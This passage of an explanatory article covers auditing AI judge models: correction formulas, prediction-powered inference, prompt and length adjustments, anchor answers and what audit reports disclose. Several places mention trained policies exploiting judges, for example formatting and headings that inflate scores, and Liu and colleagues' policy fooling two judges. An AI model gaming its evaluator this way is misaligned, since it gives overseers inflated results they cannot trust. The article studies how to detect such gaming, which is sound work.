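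On language, the judges agreed with each other as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% as high as people's agreement with each other. On the checkable requirements, it was 88% as high, so the judges' agreement there seems to reflect mostly real quality. Averaging more judges didn't close the gap with people, because the average moved toward the standard that the judges shared.

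The test requires comparing a judge with individual people, not with their average. On the checkable requirements, the correlation between a judge and the average of all three people was 0.519, compared with 0.474 between two people. The first figure is higher only because averaging removes some of the human noise, so it isn't evidence that the judges were better than human raters.

To use this test on a training gain, an auditor should have people rate answers from before and after training. A judge that agrees with people on the earlier answers may stop agreeing once the policy has learned to exploit it. The auditor can also remove the headings from the later answers and have the judges score them again. If most of the gain disappears, it came from the headings, and the human ratings can show whether the headings made the answers better.

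For factual claims, Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that needs neither people nor an answer key. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. The check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

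## Correcting an audit for judge error

To estimate a judge's error rates, an auditor can have qualified people label a random sample of the audited model's answers as right or wrong, or check the sample against an answer key. Comparing the judge's verdicts on the same sample with these results gives its true-accept rate and false-accept rate, which the auditor can use to correct the score for all the answers.

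### The correction formula

A measured score includes both the right answers and the wrong answers that the judge accepted. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the equation for the measured score to recover the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (measured score − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

The formula comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

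Model B in our earlier example had a measured score of 56%. The judge accepted 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so the model's true accuracy is (56 − 30) / (95 − 30) = 40%.

The denominator is the rate at which the judge accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the formula can't be used. A small denominator magnifies any error in the measured score. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge feedback on faulty student programs. The judges accepted more than 96% of correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of incorrect feedback. With acceptance rates of 96% and 75%, the denominator is 0.21, so an error of 1 point in the measured score becomes an error of nearly 5 points in the corrected one.

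### Error rates borrowed from another model

Labelling answers is expensive, so an auditor may want to reuse error rates from an earlier audit. But correcting model B's score with model A's false-accept rate of 10% gives (56 − 10) / (95 − 10) = 54%, far above the true 40%.

The correction also widens the gap between the two models, even though their true scores are equal. Model A's corrected score is (44 − 10) / (95 − 10) = 40%, so B now appears to be 14 points better, compared with 12 points in the raw scores.

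Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. (The brackets contain 95% intervals.)

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.3 | +4.8 |
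| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but correcting with shared error rates put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with a true-accept rate only 9 points above its false-accept rate, compared with 38 points for Qwen. Using each model's own error rates avoided this false conclusion, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

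Sharing a judge's error rates between two models can make a comparison less accurate even when the rates look similar. In the mathematics result, the judge separated right from wrong answers about as well for both models, and the small difference could have been chance, but the shared correction still roughly doubled the error in the raw comparison.

For the same reason, an auditor who measures the effect of training needs separate error rates for the model before and after it.

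### Uncertainty in the corrected score

The error rates come from a limited number of labels, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the final interval. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, their formula for the variance of the corrected score is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × f(1 − f)/w + a² × t(1 − t)/r] / (t − f)²

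where p is the measured score on n answers, a is the corrected accuracy, t is the true-accept rate and f is the false-accept rate. The labelled sample contains r right answers and w wrong ones.

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 of model B's answers, and people label another 200, of which 80 are right and 120 wrong. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is 3.1 points for the judge's raw score and 9.4 points for the corrected score. But the raw interval, from 53% to 59%, doesn't contain the true accuracy of 40%.

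About two-thirds of the sum in the square brackets comes from the false-accept rate, so labelling more wrong answers would help more than labelling more right ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Dividing them this way isn't always possible, because an auditor often can't tell which answers are wrong until someone has labelled them.

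The number of labels the formula needs is easy to underestimate. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected accuracy is zero, so the interval can extend only upward. With the same judge and a measured score of 50%, their formula would require roughly 900 labels.

### Combining human labels with judge scores

The auditor in our example could also ignore the judge and use the 200 labels directly. The margin of error would be 6.8 points, smaller than the 9.4 points from the correction formula. The formula would do better than the labels alone if the judge accepted only 10% of wrong answers.

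Prediction-powered inference uses both sources more efficiently. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a much larger unlabelled one. In an audit, the predictions are the judge's scores:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the sample)

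The weight λ controls how much the judge's scores count. Suppose people mark 43% of the sample as correct, and the judge accepts 58% of the sample but only 56% of the other answers. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the human average is slightly too high. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 43 + 0.5 × (56 − 58) = 42%. If the judge's acceptance rate is too high by the same amount on both sets, the error cancels out.

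A version called PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the estimate's uncertainty. When the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. The correction formula has no such safeguard, because it divides by a number that shrinks as the judge gets worse. The table compares the methods for model B, whose true accuracy is 40%.

| Method | Average result | Margin of error (points) |
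|---|---|---|
| 1,000 judge scores | 56% | 3.1 |
| 1,000 judge scores and 200 labels, correction formula | 40% | 9.4 |
| 200 labels | 40% | 6.8 |
| 1,000 judge scores and 200 labels, PPI++ | 40% | 5.5 |

Without the judge's scores, an auditor would need about 300 labels to reach a margin of 5.5 points, about 100 more than with them.

A less accurate judge saves fewer human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, even unlimited verdicts from such a judge would improve the estimate only as much as collecting about 16% more human labels. The paper therefore tries to predict which comparisons the judge will get right.

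The intervals can also be too narrow. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference with labels for 5% of the questions. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time on two of the three benchmarks and 95% on the third. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and the interval narrowly missed the true value.

The labelled answers must be a random sample of those in the audit. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the two sets differ. They prefer the correction formula in that case because it remains valid if the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. But many judges also respond to formatting and other features, so drawing a new sample is safer.

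### Changing the judge's instructions

Corrections after the fact would matter less if the judge made fewer errors. Soumik compared a minimal prompt with eight attempts to improve on it. The main results cover four of the eight: asking the judge in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree, giving it a rubric, asking it to reason step by step, and combining all three.

Soumik tested them on MT-Bench and LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive. The table shows the change in agreement with the correct or human verdict, in percentage points.

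| Judge | Both orders, MT-Bench | Both orders, LLMBar | Reasoning, MT-Bench | Reasoning, LLMBar | Combination, MT-Bench | Combination, LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | −4.0 | +7.2 | +13.0 | +11.5 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | −1.5 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 | +4.5 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | −11.1 | +0.4 | +3.0 | +0.7 | −8.1 |
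| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | −7.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −7.0 |

Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning was the safest choice, since it never lowered agreement. The rubric alone changed agreement by at most about 2 points, except for Llama on LLMBar, where it lowered agreement by 8 points.

Asking the judge in both orders helped on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, largely because of ties. People called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, while most judges did so on 3% or 4%, so the extra ties this method produced often matched the human verdict. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie is a mistake. An auditor should use this method only when ties are a sensible result.

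A judge's bias can rise even as its agreement improves. The combination gave Claude Sonnet 4 its largest gain on MT-Bench, but its style bias rose from +0.68 to +0.73. Four of the five judges also shifted toward longer answers, with GPT-4o's length bias going from −0.04 to +0.28. Reasoning alone reduced style bias more, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much of the bias remained. Soumik suggests giving all answers the same formatting before judging them.

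### Adjusting for length

An auditor can instead leave the verdicts alone and adjust the final score. Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates in 2024. Their method estimates how the difference in length between two answers affects the judge's verdicts, then calculates how often a model would win if the answers were equally long.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the extra length of its answers multiplies its odds by 1.5, the adjusted odds are 1 to 1 and the adjusted win rate is 50%.

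The auditor should estimate the adjustment separately for each judge, because Soumik found that some judges prefer longer answers and others don't. The adjustment doesn't correct other biases. Like the length correction described earlier, it can remove points that longer answers deserved, so it may hide part of a real improvement from training. The auditor can check for this using human labels from the same audit.

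### Using another model as a checker

In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a second model read a judge's reasoning and verdict, then give the final verdict. The first judge was Qwen2.5-72B, and most of the second models came from other model families. They tested this on multiple-choice questions with one of four misleading cues added, such as a claim that most people or leading experts had chosen a particular answer.

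Qwen was right 80.5% of the time without a checker. GPT-4o, the best single checker, raised accuracy to 82.4%. Choosing a different checker for each kind of cue raised it to 88.4%, but this requires knowing in advance which cue is present. An auditor looking for an unknown bias wouldn't know this.

A model that resists a cue may still be poor at checking another model's answers. Kimi K2.5 answered 87.5% of questions with the majority cue correctly, but was right only 40% of the time when it checked Qwen's answers. It may have deferred to Qwen's mistaken reasoning, much as the judges Brown and colleagues tested deferred to a false note.

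The gains may also come from using a better judge rather than from the checking itself. When the user stated a mistaken opinion, using GLM-5 as a checker raised accuracy from 65.5% to 89.0%. But GLM-5 was right 88.5% of the time on its own, so replacing Qwen with it would have worked almost as well.

The experiment also does not show that a checker must come from a different model family than the first judge. The same-family test paired a small Qwen model with a larger one, while the other tests used the larger one as the first judge. A fairer test would give the same first judge two equally capable checkers, one from its own family and one from another.

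### One criterion at a time

A judge that rates several qualities at once may let its overall impression affect every rating, which is called a halo effect. For example, it might give well-written prose extra points for accuracy. Sunkavalli found that asking for each essay score in a separate call halved the effect. The judges' halo effect wasn't clearly larger than that of trained people, so an auditor shouldn't assume human ratings are free of it.

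Judges can also overlook violations when they have many rules to check. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge a response that encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin. The judge found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when that rule was part of a larger set.

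The judges were almost always more lenient with the larger set of rules, and the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Asking them to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did. Judging each criterion in a separate call avoids the problem, but a rubric with 20 criteria then needs 20 calls for each answer.

Some criteria don't need a judge. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that judges could repeatedly give the same verdict while changing their reasons, particularly when they had to count words. It recommends using code for anything that code can check.

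### Fixed versions and anchor answers

An auditor who compares scores over time should use the same version of the judge throughout, but the company that provides it may withdraw that version or start using its name for a different model.

An auditor can detect such changes by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of anchor answers that humans have already scored. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes in severity between versions. A small set can be enough because both versions score the same essays, so differences in essay quality cancel out. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, would have required about 100 essays.

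Auditors can also use the anchors to correct the judge's scores. If a judge scores the anchors an average of 80 points lower than people do, the auditor adds 80 points to the judge's other scores. This kind of correction reduced the apparent 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to 0.1 points. For Amazon Nova Lite, it also cut the share of essays that passed on the human score but failed on the judge's score from 56% to 10%. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 anchor essays were enough to remove most of the error that this method can remove. The correction can't fix a judge's disagreements with people about individual essays.

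An auditor can check whether the judge has changed by having it score old anchors (answers that are already labelled) again. This doesn't show whether the audited model has learned to exploit the judge, so the auditor also needs newly labelled answers from that model.

### Google's guidance

Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

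- **Stability:** Score the same output several times. Large differences suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- **Agreement with people:** Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for agreement by chance.
- **Several judges:** Have separate judges score one criterion each, and compare the verdicts of at least two different models.

Correcting for chance makes a large difference. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

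κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If 90 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100, it agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is zero. In tests by Norman and colleagues, this correction lowered the judges' agreement on MT-Bench by 33 to 41 points. The judges' ranking also varied by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so an auditor should test a judge on the kind of task it will grade.

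The other two checks are weaker evidence, because judges can be consistently biased and often share errors. Google suggests that comparing models can help teams notice when evaluations are getting worse, without needing immediate human review. A new disagreement between models would be a useful warning.

### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections treat the human labels or answer key as correct, so if those are wrong, the corrected score will be wrong too. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and leave disagreement between people for future work.

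Suppose people accept all of model B's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, because those wrong answers are confident and well formatted. They will label 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 52% of the answers as correct. Prediction-powered inference and the correction formula will then both give about 52% instead of the true 40%. More labels from the same people would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

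People share some of the judges' preferences, as Contreras found for length. Asking people to check specific facts or calculations may reduce the effect of these preferences, but hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't remove them. Having two people label each answer independently can reveal unclear cases, but not mistakes that both make.

Labels are hardest to get for the most difficult tasks, such as judging the research proposals in TASTE. With only 50 labels in our example, the margin of error from PPI++ would be 10.6 points instead of 5.5. If a model can do work that the available experts can't reliably check, even a large sample of their labels may not give the model's true accuracy.

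### What an audit should disclose

A reader can't correct a published score without knowing how the judge performed on the audited model's answers. For model B, a useful report would include the judge's 56% acceptance rate on 1,000 answers, along with its acceptance rates of 95% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones in a labelled sample of 200. It would also include the corrected PPI++ estimate of 40%, with an interval from 34.5% to 45.5%.

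Fiedler recommends reporting most of the statistical details below. The others follow from the problems with versions, labels and shared biases.

- **The judge:** its exact version, instructions and settings, and the dates on which it scored the answers.
- **Links to training:** whether the same judge or a related model supplied rewards or training text for the audited model.
- **The labels:** how many there were, how the auditor chose the answers, who labelled them and how often the labellers agreed.
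- **Error rates:** the true-accept and false-accept rates for each audited model, with their margins of error. If the auditor used one model's rates for another, the report should justify it.
- **The correction:** the raw score, the corrected score and the method used. For a comparison between models, the report should also give an interval for the difference.
- **The interval:** whether it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, the human labels and repeated runs of the judge.
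- **The answers:** a random sample with the judge's verdicts, including some high-scoring ones. Liu and colleagues discovered that their policy was fooling two judges only by reading its answers.

If the judge barely separates right answers from wrong ones, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favorable result.
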